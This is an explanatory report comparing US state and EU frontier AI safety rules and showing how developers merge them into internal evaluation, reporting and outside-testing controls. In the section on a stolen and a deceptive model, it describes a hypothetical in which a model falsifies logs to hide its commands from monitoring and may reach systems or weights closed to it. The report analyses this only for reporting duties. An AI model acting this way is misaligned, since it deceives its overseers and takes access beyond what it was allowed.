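# How AI developers turn overlapping external safety standards into internal evaluation practice

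## Which outside standards does an AI developer face, and what does reconciling them involve?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, and a growing number of outside documents set out how they should do it. These external standards include laws, codes of practice, technical standards, government guidance and public promises by the companies themselves. Different bodies wrote them for different purposes, so they overlap but do not match. Two standards may require much the same test but define the danger differently and require the results to be sent to different offices. Reconciling the standards means meeting all of them with one internal practice, including deciding what to do where they differ.

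A large American developer releasing a new model worldwide may face questions from several outside parties about the same few weeks of testing, each in different terms. California requires the developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the day of release. If it has signed the European Union's code of practice, it must also send a separate report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, before the model reaches the European market. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, may want to test the model before release. It has testing agreements with five developers, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI rules. An auditor who certifies the company's management procedures will check that staff followed them, regardless of what the model can do. A corporate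 customer may ask how all of this corresponds to federal guidance on AI risk.

### From statute to public promise

Some outside standards are legally binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties fall only on those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These larger developers must publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk (the statute calls it a "frontier AI framework", but "frontier safety framework" is the more common term). They must also publish a transparency report with every new frontier model and, normally every three months, send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of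 catastrophic risk from models they use in-house. The law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it (AGORA's archive copy, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The EU's AI Act covers more models. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, start at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. According to a comparison of the laws by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, the AI Office can add a smaller model or exempt a larger one. Providers of models under these rules must evaluate them, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, ask for access to a model to test it, require safeguards,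 or have the model withdrawn from the market.

EU fines for model providers can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 101*. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. However, the AI Office describes technical dialogue with companies as its first tool and reserves its enforcement powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Two more state laws similar to California's, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, take effect on 1 January 2027.

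The AI Act states its duties for these models in broad terms and leaves the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that a company can rely on it to show that it meets the Act. Signatories listed in the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

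The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. The standard mainly governs the organisation rather than any particular model. It covers who is responsible for AI risk, how the company assesses that risk, and how it corrects mistakes. An annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. Accredited auditors certify companies against the standard, typically for three years with annual checks. The law does not require companies to follow it, but those that don't may lose customers who want to see a certificate. In *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, which compares the standard with the AI Act and American guidance, Dhiman (2026) writes that the pressure to certify comes from markets and contracts.

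That American guidance is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, released in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and describes the outcomes an organisation should aim for under each. Nobody certifies compliance or fines a company for ignoring it. It has influence because federal agencies refer to it and buyers treat it as a baseline.

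Public commitments have the least legal force. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that leading AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and more companies joined later (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds at which they would consider a risk intolerable. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A company that breaks these promises faces criticism and bad grades from outside groups, but no penalty under the commitments themselves.

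### How voluntary the voluntary standards are

Only the statutes are formally compulsory. The other standards bind to different degrees, and the Code of Practice is the clearest example. Meta could decline the Code, but the AI Act still applies to it. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company outside the Code must demonstrate compliance by other adequate means and report its measures to the AI Office. The Commission expects it to explain why those measures suffice, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with the Code's, so a company may well end up measuring itself against the Code even after declining it. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how the company works.

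Signatories benefit because the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code and considers their commitments when it sets a fine. They may withdraw from the Code at any time, but their legal obligations stay the same.

SB 53 gives force to voluntary promises in another way. The developer writes its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalise it for departing from them, but the statute sets no level of danger at which a developer must stop. A Seoul-style promise, such as not deploying a model whose risks the company cannot contain, becomes enforceable against a large developer once it is in the published framework. California's legislature acknowledged that it was building on existing practice, noting in its findings that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily but that their reporting was not all consistent or sufficient.

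The developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The law therefore holds the developer to the commitments in the current version, which gives its lawyers a reason to keep the wording loose.

Technical standards and guidance can gain legal force in the same way. SB 53 requires the framework to describe the developer's approach to incorporating national and international standards. If a company commits to following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, the Attorney General can check whether it does. For incident reports, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law or guidance document as equivalent to California's own reporting rules. A developer that chooses to follow the designated law or guidance violates state law if it fails to comply with it.

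The standards are still not interchangeable. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that a company's management system conforms to that standard, and Dhiman calls it a category error to treat the certificate as proof of compliance with the AI Act. Meeting what EU law calls a harmonised standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. Dhiman writes mainly about the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring. The Act's clause on the most advanced models, which METR quotes, similarly lets a provider comply with a harmonised standard, follow an approved code, or show the Commission an adequate alternative.

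US government testing is harder to classify as voluntary or mandatory. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the federal government access to models before release. In the same month, CSIS reports, the government used an export control directive to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models. Developers deciding whether to take part in the scheme therefore know that officials can also impose binding restrictions.

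### From threat model to release decision

Although the standards differ in how binding they are, they apply to a sequence of work that looks similar across developers. METR (2025) published a template framework, based mainly on the Code, that covers identifying risks, analysing them, and then determining whether they are acceptable. Companies usually divide this work into five steps.

Reconciling the standards begins with a threat model, a written account of who could do serious harm with the AI model and how. Testers use it to decide what to look for. For biological weapons, it might describe someone with a little university training who gets stuck on the practical laboratory steps that textbooks leave out.

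The developer then evaluates the model, partly through automated tests in which the model answers several hundred questions about laboratory troubleshooting and a program scores the answers. Other evaluations depend on human specialists, who may spend days trying to get dangerous help from the model, or run a study of how much further novices get with it than without it.

The company then compares the results with a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. In the biological case, the threshold might be that the model gives a novice substantial help towards a working weapon. Test scores alone rarely show whether a model has reached such a threshold, because someone has to judge how a score on troubleshooting questions relates to what a person could do in a laboratory. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess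 their thresholds, but lets them choose the levels.

A committee reviews the results together with the proposed safeguards. SB 53 requires the framework to cover how the company reviews both when deciding whether to deploy, but it does not prescribe a committee or its membership. The Code is more detailed about roles. Its Measure 8.1, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute (2025), commits signatories to define, assign and document responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation.

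The last step is deciding whether to release the model, release it with more safeguards, or hold it back. Measure 4.2 of the Code ties such decisions to whether the company has deemed the risks acceptable, and it covers development and use as well as release. SB 53 likewise applies the review to extensive use inside the company. The company may therefore face its first such decision weeks before any customer sees the model, when staff want to start working with it.

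The steps also repeat. If the committee finds the safeguards too weak, engineers strengthen them and the testers test them again. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) treats model evaluations as part of a model's whole lifecycle, and its signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work. A company that tested only once, just before launch, would struggle to reconcile that with the Code.

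### A small reconciliation

To fit several standards to this one sequence, a company first splits each standard into obligations, which are its individual requirements. It then writes controls, which are internal rules or procedures that each have a named owner and meet one or more obligations. Evidence is the record, such as a test result or a signed decision, showing that somebody carried out the control. A crosswalk is a table that matches one standard's obligations to another's, or to the company's controls.

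For example, suppose the company adopts a control for outside testing that requires the head of evaluations to give an independent evaluator access to every new frontier model at least twenty business days before release. The evidence is the access log and the evaluator's report. A crosswalk for that control could look like this.

| Standard | Obligation | How the control meets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
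| Code of Practice | Engage independent external evaluators and give them adequate time; the Code recommends at least twenty business days | The access period matches the recommendation |
| Code of Practice | Describe their involvement in a report to the AI Office before the model goes on the EU market | The evaluator's report supplies the content |
| SB 53 | Publish, no later than deployment, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part | The public summary draws on the same report |

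One control meets three obligations, but the exceptions are harder to reconcile. The Code lets a signatory skip the outside evaluator when a new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. California never requires an outside evaluator, but a large developer must still disclose the extent of third-party involvement, even if there was none. Reconciling these rules means choosing between two approaches, and the crosswalk does not determine which one to use. The company can send every model for outside testing, which exceeds both standards and is simple to run. Or it can write the Code's exception into its control, in which case someone has to judge that the new model qualifies, record the reasons, and make sure the Californian report states that no outsider took part.

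The standards therefore leave companies to decide first what to merge. Without that decision, according to Dhiman, security staff tend to pursue the ISO certificate, engineers adopt NIST's framework and lawyers read the AI Act, and each group keeps its own inventory and risk register. This description is based on practitioners' accounts, and Dhiman's own merged scheme has not yet been tested in the field. Dhiman also warns against merging too much. A system can be classed as high-risk under EU law even when the company measures the remaining risk as modest, and a sound register records both ratings instead of averaging them.

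The company also has to decide what to automate. Software can record when the evaluator gained access, score a bank of questions and block a launch until someone signs off. It is much less clear that software should judge whether a new model is similar enough to an old one to skip outside testing, since two specialists with the same results might disagree.

Someone must then have the authority to decide. If the manager whose launch date is at stake can also waive the outside evaluation, it is likely to be skipped for the release where it matters most. The Code mentions independent risk staff as one sign of a healthy risk culture, but the company has to name the person who can delay a launch.

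## Where do the standards agree and where do they differ?

Before a large American developer can merge its obligations, it has to compare them, mostly across four regimes: SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice.

The three state laws are very similar. They share one regulatory template, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, and their definitions of catastrophic risk match almost word for word. New York's law started out quite different. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December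 after legislators agreed to change it. The changes became law on 27 March 2026 and brought the act into line with California's, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

The table below follows the legal texts: AGORA's copy of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the Code's chapter from Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The starting dates and the EU's compute threshold and list of named risks come from METR's comparison.

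| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | Code of Practice (EU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is covered | Developers of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | As SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | As SB 53 | Signatories with a model above 10²⁵ operations, with exceptions in both directions; no revenue test |
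| Which risks | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident involving: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; or loss of control | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; any other systemic risk the company identifies |
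| Which documents | Framework; report with each new model; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports | As SB 53, with a more detailed framework; disclosure statement every two years | As SB 53, with machine-readable risk summaries; yearly disclosure statement; yearly outside audit | Framework; report on each model; incident reports |
| Who receives them | The public; Office of Emergency Services | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; the state's emergency management agency; the Attorney General | The AI Office; national authorities for some incidents; the public gets summaries where risk management requires it |
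| From what date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

Summaries of these laws are worth checking against the statutes. CSIS's otherwise useful comparison gives Illinois a 15-day window for reporting incidents, but the Act allows 72 hours, so a compliance team that copied the figure into its crosswalk could file late. The comparison also says SB 53 takes effect in January 2027 instead of January 2026.

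Some differences between the states are administrative. For instance, the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois cover who owns the company and whom officials can contact. New York's law also lacks the whistleblower protections in the other two states' laws.

Any developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. However, all three statutes penalize only large developers for failing to report, so a start-up with less than $500 million in revenue must report but faces no fine under these laws if it doesn't.

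Many models fall in the tenfold gap between the EU's compute threshold and that of the US state laws. Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Both counts are probably too low, since developers seldom publish their training compute. If the proportions are roughly right, most models subject to the EU's heaviest duties fall outside the state laws. A company can also cross the state threshold by training an existing model further, because the state laws count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

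### Agreement on how, disagreement on what

CSIS compared nine frameworks, including a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 and a proposal by Anthropic, and concluded that they converge on how to govern a model. They consistently call for a written safety framework, its publication in some form, an assessment of the model's risks, and steps to reduce those risks. CSIS found less agreement on what to govern, since the frameworks differ on which companies have duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count, and how much harm makes a risk catastrophic.

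SB 53 and the Code both require a company to set levels of danger in advance, which SB 53 calls thresholds and the Code calls systemic risk tiers. Both also expect the company to review its framework about once a year, and to consider how adequate its safeguards are when deciding whether to go ahead with a model. A company can use one process to do all of this for both.

The disagreement over what to govern is clearest with harmful manipulation, which the Code lists and SB 53 does not. If a model could shift the political views of large numbers of people, a signatory to the Code would have to write risk scenarios for that ability, evaluate the model for it, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Under SB 53, swinging an election would not qualify by itself. The ability would matter only if it contributed to one of the law's listed dangers, such as a model swindling people without human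 oversight, and if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion.

The company can still run one testing programme, since SB 53 does not stop it from testing for more than the law requires. Writing one framework for both regimes is harder. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the statute defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks. If the company publishes a single document, it's unclear whether the Attorney General could enforce the part about manipulation. A cautious lawyer might move that part into a separate European document, and staff would then have to keep the two consistent.

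SB 53 names murder, assault, extortion and theft by a model acting without oversight, but the European Code's four named risks do not mention these crimes. A signatory might identify them under loss of control or in the Code's open-ended search for other systemic risks. A developer that adopts the Code's list therefore has to check whether it has covered everything in SB 53's.

CSIS attributes the agreement on method largely to the small number of people and companies involved. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, publicly supported the vetoed California bill and then chaired one of the working groups that drafted the Code. Mostly the same few developers commented on all the texts. The regimes did not reach the same measures independently, so their agreement is weak evidence that the measures work. CSIS describes the measures as the minimum the various parties could accept.

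### Five relations between two obligations

When two obligations look similar, what the company should do depends on how exactly they relate.

The standards sometimes set the same requirement. California and New York both require developers to publish a changed framework within 30 days, and Illinois will too once its framework duty begins in 2028, so one control covers all three states.

California, New York and Illinois all let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reports, but their conditions differ. New York also requires copies of the reports that developers send to federal authorities, and Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires independent audits. A federal standard without audits could therefore replace California's rules but leave Illinois's in place.

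One state's law may also require everything another's does, and more. Illinois requires the report on each new model to include the same summaries of risk assessments as California, but in machine-readable form. A report that meets the Illinois requirement will therefore meet California's on this point, but not necessarily the reverse, so the company should design its control to meet the stricter requirement. The same applies to frameworks, where New York's requirement is stricter. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" ten topics, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them.

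Standards can define the same risk differently. SB 53 and the Code both address cyberattacks that use AI, but SB 53 counts an attack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. METR lists the Code's category as cyber offence, with no such limit. A model that greatly helps a human hacker is therefore a concern under the Code but may not be one under SB 53. This difference affects the choice of tests. Measuring what a model can do alone does not show how much it adds to a skilled person's abilities, so a company that ran only that kind of test would have a gap in its European assessment.

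California, New York and Illinois all require companies to report critical safety incidents, and they define these incidents in the same words. Their deadlines differ: California allows 15 days, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A company that reports within 72 hours of first having good reason to believe an incident occurred will meet all three deadlines.

Finally, two obligations could be incompatible, so that meeting one means breaking the other. No clear example has emerged among these four regimes. Most of the duties set a minimum, which a company can exceed to satisfy a stricter rule elsewhere. Each state law also describes its duties as cumulative with those under other laws.

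The standards come closest to conflicting over redaction. California's SB 53 lets a company remove material from its published documents to comply with federal or state law, but does not mention foreign law. If EU law prohibited publishing a detail that California required, the company would have to justify removing it on another ground, such as trade secrets or cybersecurity. This conflict seems unlikely because California mainly requires summaries. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

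### A stolen model and a deceptive one

Incident reporting illustrates these distinctions because the regimes differ in their deadlines and definitions. Suppose a large developer has signed the Code and falls under all three state laws. In early 2027, intruders copy the weights of its newest model, but nobody has been hurt. Weights are the numerical parameters produced by training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

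California requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. New York and Illinois use the same wording, so none of the three requires a report here. The states' 24-hour rule does not change this, even if the thieves seem dangerous, because it applies to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and a theft that has injured nobody is not yet a critical safety incident. The duty to report may arise later if someone uses the stolen model to hurt people, so the company has a reason to keep following the case after it has closed the security hole.

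SB 53's whistleblower rules contain a second, wider definition, under which a theft of weights also counts if it causes damage to or loss of property. This definition helps determine which employees the law protects, but it does not widen the company's duty to report. A crosswalk that used this definition would list a reporting obligation that doesn't exist.

Under the Code, the company must report the theft, even if nobody was injured. Signatories must report serious cybersecurity breaches, which explicitly include the theft of model weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. They must also report a breach if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model was involved. The initial report covers seven points, including the harm, the chain of events, and what the company has done or plans to do. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks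 until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act sets the general duty to report serious incidents, as the European Commission (2025) noted in draft guidance on incident reporting. The five-day limit and the explicit mention of model weights come from the Code. A company that had not signed the Code would have to work out from the Act's definitions whether a theft of weights that injured nobody was a serious incident.

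Now suppose that nobody breaks in, but staff using the model internally to write software discover that it has been falsifying log entries to hide some of its commands from the company's monitoring system. No harm has resulted.

All three state laws can treat this deception as a critical safety incident even though nobody was injured. It must have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, as it did here, and it must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The second condition requires judgement. It is probably not met if the hidden commands only deleted temporary files, but the case for reporting is much stronger if they gave the model access to systems that staff had closed to it.

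If the company concludes that the condition is met, it has 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services and 72 hours to tell the responsible offices in New York and Illinois. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, which may be the police.

The Code's glossary definition of deception fits this case, but deception alone does not trigger the Code's deadlines for reporting an incident. Those deadlines apply to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and infringements of fundamental rights. Without any of these, the falsified logs appear to be what the Code calls a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The company considers near misses when it looks for risks,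 and a near miss that suggests a model's risks are unacceptable can require an early review of the company's framework. Neither step involves an incident report to the AI Office.

If the model also gained access to its own weights in secure storage, the five-day deadline would apply, because the Code's definition of exfiltration covers access by the model itself. Even without that access, a company could reasonably decide that tampering with its monitoring was serious enough to report, because the Code's examples of cybersecurity breaches are not exhaustive.

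| Regime | Weights stolen, nobody injured | Model deceptively subverts its developer's controls, no harm yet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | No report required | 15 days, if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | No report required | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| SB 315 | No report required | 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Code of Practice | 5 days | No report required, unless it also involves the weights or another serious breach |

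All three states apply the 24-hour rule to incidents that meet their definition and pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

Applying the shortest deadline everywhere works across the states, which share a definition of a reportable incident, but not across the states and the Code, whose definitions differ. Suppose the company's rule is to report every critical safety incident within 24 hours, using the American definition. The theft does not meet that definition, so nobody reports it, and the company misses the five-day European deadline. If the rule uses the Code's list of serious incidents instead, the company overlooks the deceptive model and may miss three American deadlines.

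The company can avoid both mistakes by escalating any event that might meet either definition. Someone must then decide under each regime whether to report it and to whom. Sending every report to every authority would avoid that decision, but it would spread details of a security breach to offices that do not require them. The state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but they let officials share the reports with other parts of government.

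The deadlines also run from different moments. Suppose a monitoring alert arrives on Monday, by noon on Wednesday staff have enough facts to form a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, and a committee confirms it on Friday. Illinois counts its 72 hours from the reasonable belief, so the report is due at noon on Saturday. New York's text mentions both the reasonable belief and a formal determination, so a careful company would count from whichever came first. California counts from when the developer discovers the incident but does not define discovery. To show that it met any of these deadlines, a company needs a record of what its staff knew and when. Staff have to start that record before anyone is sure the event is reportable.

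## How are many standards turned into one set of controls?

A comparison of standards shows where a company's obligations overlap, but staff still need rules they can follow. *UGAF-ITS* (Butt, Iqbal and Iqbal, 2026) gives one of the more explicit accounts of how to turn such a comparison into rules. It merges ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems into a single set of controls for AI in transport, such as smart traffic signals. It does not cover the Code of Practice or SB 53, but the same steps should work for any written obligations.

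### From clause to control

The first step is to split each standard into obligations that can be checked one at a time. For each obligation, Butt and colleagues record its source, a one-sentence summary of what it requires, and the minimum evidence that would show compliance. Splitting matters because a single clause often contains several duties. If a clause requires a company to hire outside evaluators, give them enough time and report their findings, the company could do the first and neglect the others, and a crosswalk that treated the clause as one item would not show the failure.

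They then label each obligation by subject, type of duty, kind of evidence, responsible role and stage of the system's life. The labels narrow the search for matches, which is necessary because the 154 obligations form 11,781 possible pairs.

The analyst puts each candidate pair of obligations through three tests. In the intent test, the analyst checks whether both obligations require the same action on the same thing. If they don't, they stay separate, however similar the wording. In the evidence test, the analyst checks whether one document would satisfy an assessor asking about either obligation. If it wouldn't, the two can still share a control, but it needs more than one record. In the strictness test, the analyst checks whether every way of meeting one obligation would also meet the other.

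One obligation is stricter than another if every practice that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, but not the reverse. For example, a 72-hour reporting deadline is stricter than a 15-day one. When each obligation allows some practices that the other rules out, the control must satisfy both. The analyst records the kind of match for each pair, using terms much like the five relations between obligations described above.

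Butt and colleagues illustrate this with twelve obligations about data. Checking that data are complete and representative is a different action from examining them for bias, so they made bias a separate control. They based the data quality control on Article 10 of the AI Act because it is more detailed than ISO/IEC 42001, and any company that satisfies it also satisfies the ISO requirements. One provision, which permits companies to process sensitive personal data to detect bias, had no counterpart in the other standards, so they kept it as an AI Act extension.

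Developers combine matched obligations into one control and link it to all its sources, including the weaker ones, so an ISO auditor can still find the ISO requirement behind a control that follows the AI Act's wording. Where one standard prevails, a short decision record gives the reason.

The control then needs an owner and evidence. Butt and colleagues separate the party that produces the evidence from the party that is accountable for it. For example, a roadside contractor may collect traffic data while a transport authority carries the legal duty. The contractor then has to produce the record, the authority has to accept it, and a contract links the two. An AI developer that hires outside evaluators is in a similar position, because the evaluators write the report but the developer is accountable to the regulator.

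Finally, someone traces every obligation through a control to a record, and every record back to an obligation. If an obligation doesn't lead to a record, the company cannot prove it met that obligation. Staff should stop producing any record that no standard requires, unless they have another reason to keep it.

### Independent external evaluation

Outside testing of new models is a good test case for this because the standards treat it so differently. The Code's terms, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, are the most detailed. Before a model goes on the EU market, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it. The duty applies to each risk separately, so a biosecurity laboratory's tests of a model's knowledge of pathogens do not meet the duty for cyberattacks. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and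 adequate information security.

The Code's glossary (European Commission, 2025) defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. The definition does not specify what share of an evaluator's income can come from one developer before the evaluator counts as dependent, so a company has to set its own limit.

Evaluators must have enough time, access, information and computing power. Where appropriate, access includes the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, since a model that refuses dangerous requests may look less capable than it is. The company must not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without their permission.

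The Code's exemption for similarly safe models has several conditions. The earlier model used for comparison must have been through the full process or on the market before the Code. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. There must also be no known difference that could materially increase the risk. A second exemption applies if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none. The company must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

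The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for twenty business days. A company that starts with a call and then gives evaluators twenty days of access therefore needs at least eight weeks before launch, plus time to sign contracts.

Developers should take obligations from the official text, because copies can differ. In the European Commission's version, differences in architecture or affordances, such as access to tools, could disqualify a model from the similar-safety exemption. The Future of Life Institute's web edition lists only differences in capabilities, propensities and safety mitigations. A team working from the web edition might overlook a model that has the same abilities as before but can now run commands on a user's computer.

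The Code requires signatories to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if it qualifies as similarly safe. The update rests on a full risk assessment, but signatories need not redo parts that are still appropriate. They therefore don't have to repeat the external evaluation every six months, and seem to need a new one only when the old one no longer fits the model.

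SB 53 requires less. A model card can serve as the disclosure of third-party involvement, according to the law firm ZwillGen, and a large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, but the final law does not require them.

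NIST's framework is less strict about who does the testing. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments that involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, or both. ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to document how it verifies and validates its AI systems and to audit its own management system impartially, but it does not require outsiders to test a model.

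Requirements for outside audits and outside evaluations concern different things, so they fail the intent test and need separate controls, though they are easy to confuse in a crosswalk. The audits that California dropped, like those Illinois will require from 2028, would have checked whether a company follows its own safety rules. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group of AI developers, leaves such compliance assessments out of its report on third-party assessment.

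The Frontier Model Forum divides third-party assessments of a model's safety into confirmatory assessments, which examine the developer's own tests and reasoning, and robustness assessments, which apply different methods. An outside review that only covered the developer's methods would count as third-party involvement in a Californian report, but it would probably not satisfy the Code, which requires outsiders to conduct evaluations themselves.

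The Code's exemptions allow a company to comply with it without meeting NIST's framework, even though the Code looks stricter. For example, if a new model qualifies as similarly safe, the people who built it could run all the remaining tests. This could satisfy the Code but not Measure 1.3, which calls for someone other than the front-line developers to be involved. Conversely, a company that always used internal experts from another team could meet Measure 1.3 but breach the Code, so the control has to satisfy both.

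| Obligation | Match with the Code's duty to have outsiders test the model | What happens to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code: give evaluators adequate access, time and resources | Same subject, further conditions | Becomes part of the control |
| SB 53: publish the extent of third-party involvement | Same subject, different action | Linked to the control, with its own record |
| NIST's framework: involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not build the system | Overlaps, neither is stricter | The control satisfies both |
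| ISO/IEC 42001: document how the company verifies and validates its systems | Partial overlap | The evaluators' report supplies some of the evidence |
| SB 315: have an outside auditor check compliance each year | Different subject | Separate control |

The resulting control could read as follows:

For each new frontier model, the head of evaluations appoints qualified evaluators independent of the company to test the model for every systemic risk the company has identified. The company gives them the access they need, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, at least twenty business days before release. If the model meets the Code's test for similarly safe models, or an early search finds no qualified evaluator, the company assigns the testing to employees who did not build the model. The head of evaluations records the reason and any added uncertainty. By release, the company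 publishes the extent of outside involvement. By then, it also sends the AI Office either the evaluators' available reports and its reasons for choosing them, or its reasons for using none.

The evidence consists of the evaluators' qualifications and contracts, the access log, their reports, any exemption decision, the published model card and the submission to the AI Office. The contracts matter because the Code gives evaluators control over the publication of their findings. Without a clause letting the company pass the report to the AI Office, the company could lack the record it needs even if the evaluation goes well. Alternatively, the company can have the evaluators send details of their access and resources directly to the AI Office.

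Several related obligations remain unmet:

- The Code also requires free access for independent evaluators after release, with published criteria for choosing them. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. METR's template framework puts outside assessors of this kind under post-market monitoring, which suggests a separate control.
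- The six-monthly report to the AI Office covers far more than external evaluation.
- ISO/IEC 42001 still requires internal audits and management reviews, and Illinois will require its yearly outside audit.
- Measure 1.3 of NIST's framework also calls for consulting users, outside experts and affected communities as necessary.

The control also starts with release, so a model used only inside the company could go without any outside test. Better matching would not fix this, since none of these standards clearly requires an outside test before internal use.

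### What the published figures measure

Butt and colleagues reduced their 154 obligations to 12 controls, supported by 20 evidence records. They report 45.9% less evidence and 91.7% coverage for three-tier deployments, which have AI in vehicles, at the roadside and in the cloud. These figures describe the catalogue of obligations and controls, and nobody has tested whether a company using it would comply with the three standards.

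Their software measures coverage as the share of obligations that lead to an active control. In a three-tier system, it covers 94.5% of the 55 ISO obligations, 91.9% of the 37 from the AI Act and 88.7% of the 62 from NIST, for a simple average of 91.7%. Together, these make up 141 of the 154 obligations. The researchers say the other 13 involve matters that technical controls cannot handle, such as internal audits and conformity paperwork. However, the paper also reports that all 154 obligations lead to at least one control, which is inconsistent with these figures.

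The researchers call this coverage "scoped" because they left out about eight of the AI Act's roughly 45 high-risk obligations and ten of the NIST framework's 72 items before counting. If those counted as unmet, coverage would fall to about 76% for each. Leaving some out was reasonable, since the AI Act items concern regulatory procedures and outside bodies. But the NIST items include engagement with stakeholders, which a company can do. Coverage also gives a binding legal duty the same weight as a voluntary suggestion.

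The evidence figure compares the 20 merged records with the 37 documents that separate compliance programmes would produce: 15 for ISO/IEC 42001, 12 for the AI Act and 10 for NIST's framework. The researchers compiled that list from the standards and did not observe a company producing the documents. The reduction would be 39.4% with a baseline of 33 documents and 51.2% with a baseline of 41. In two smaller hypothetical systems, the reduction was 50% and 25%.

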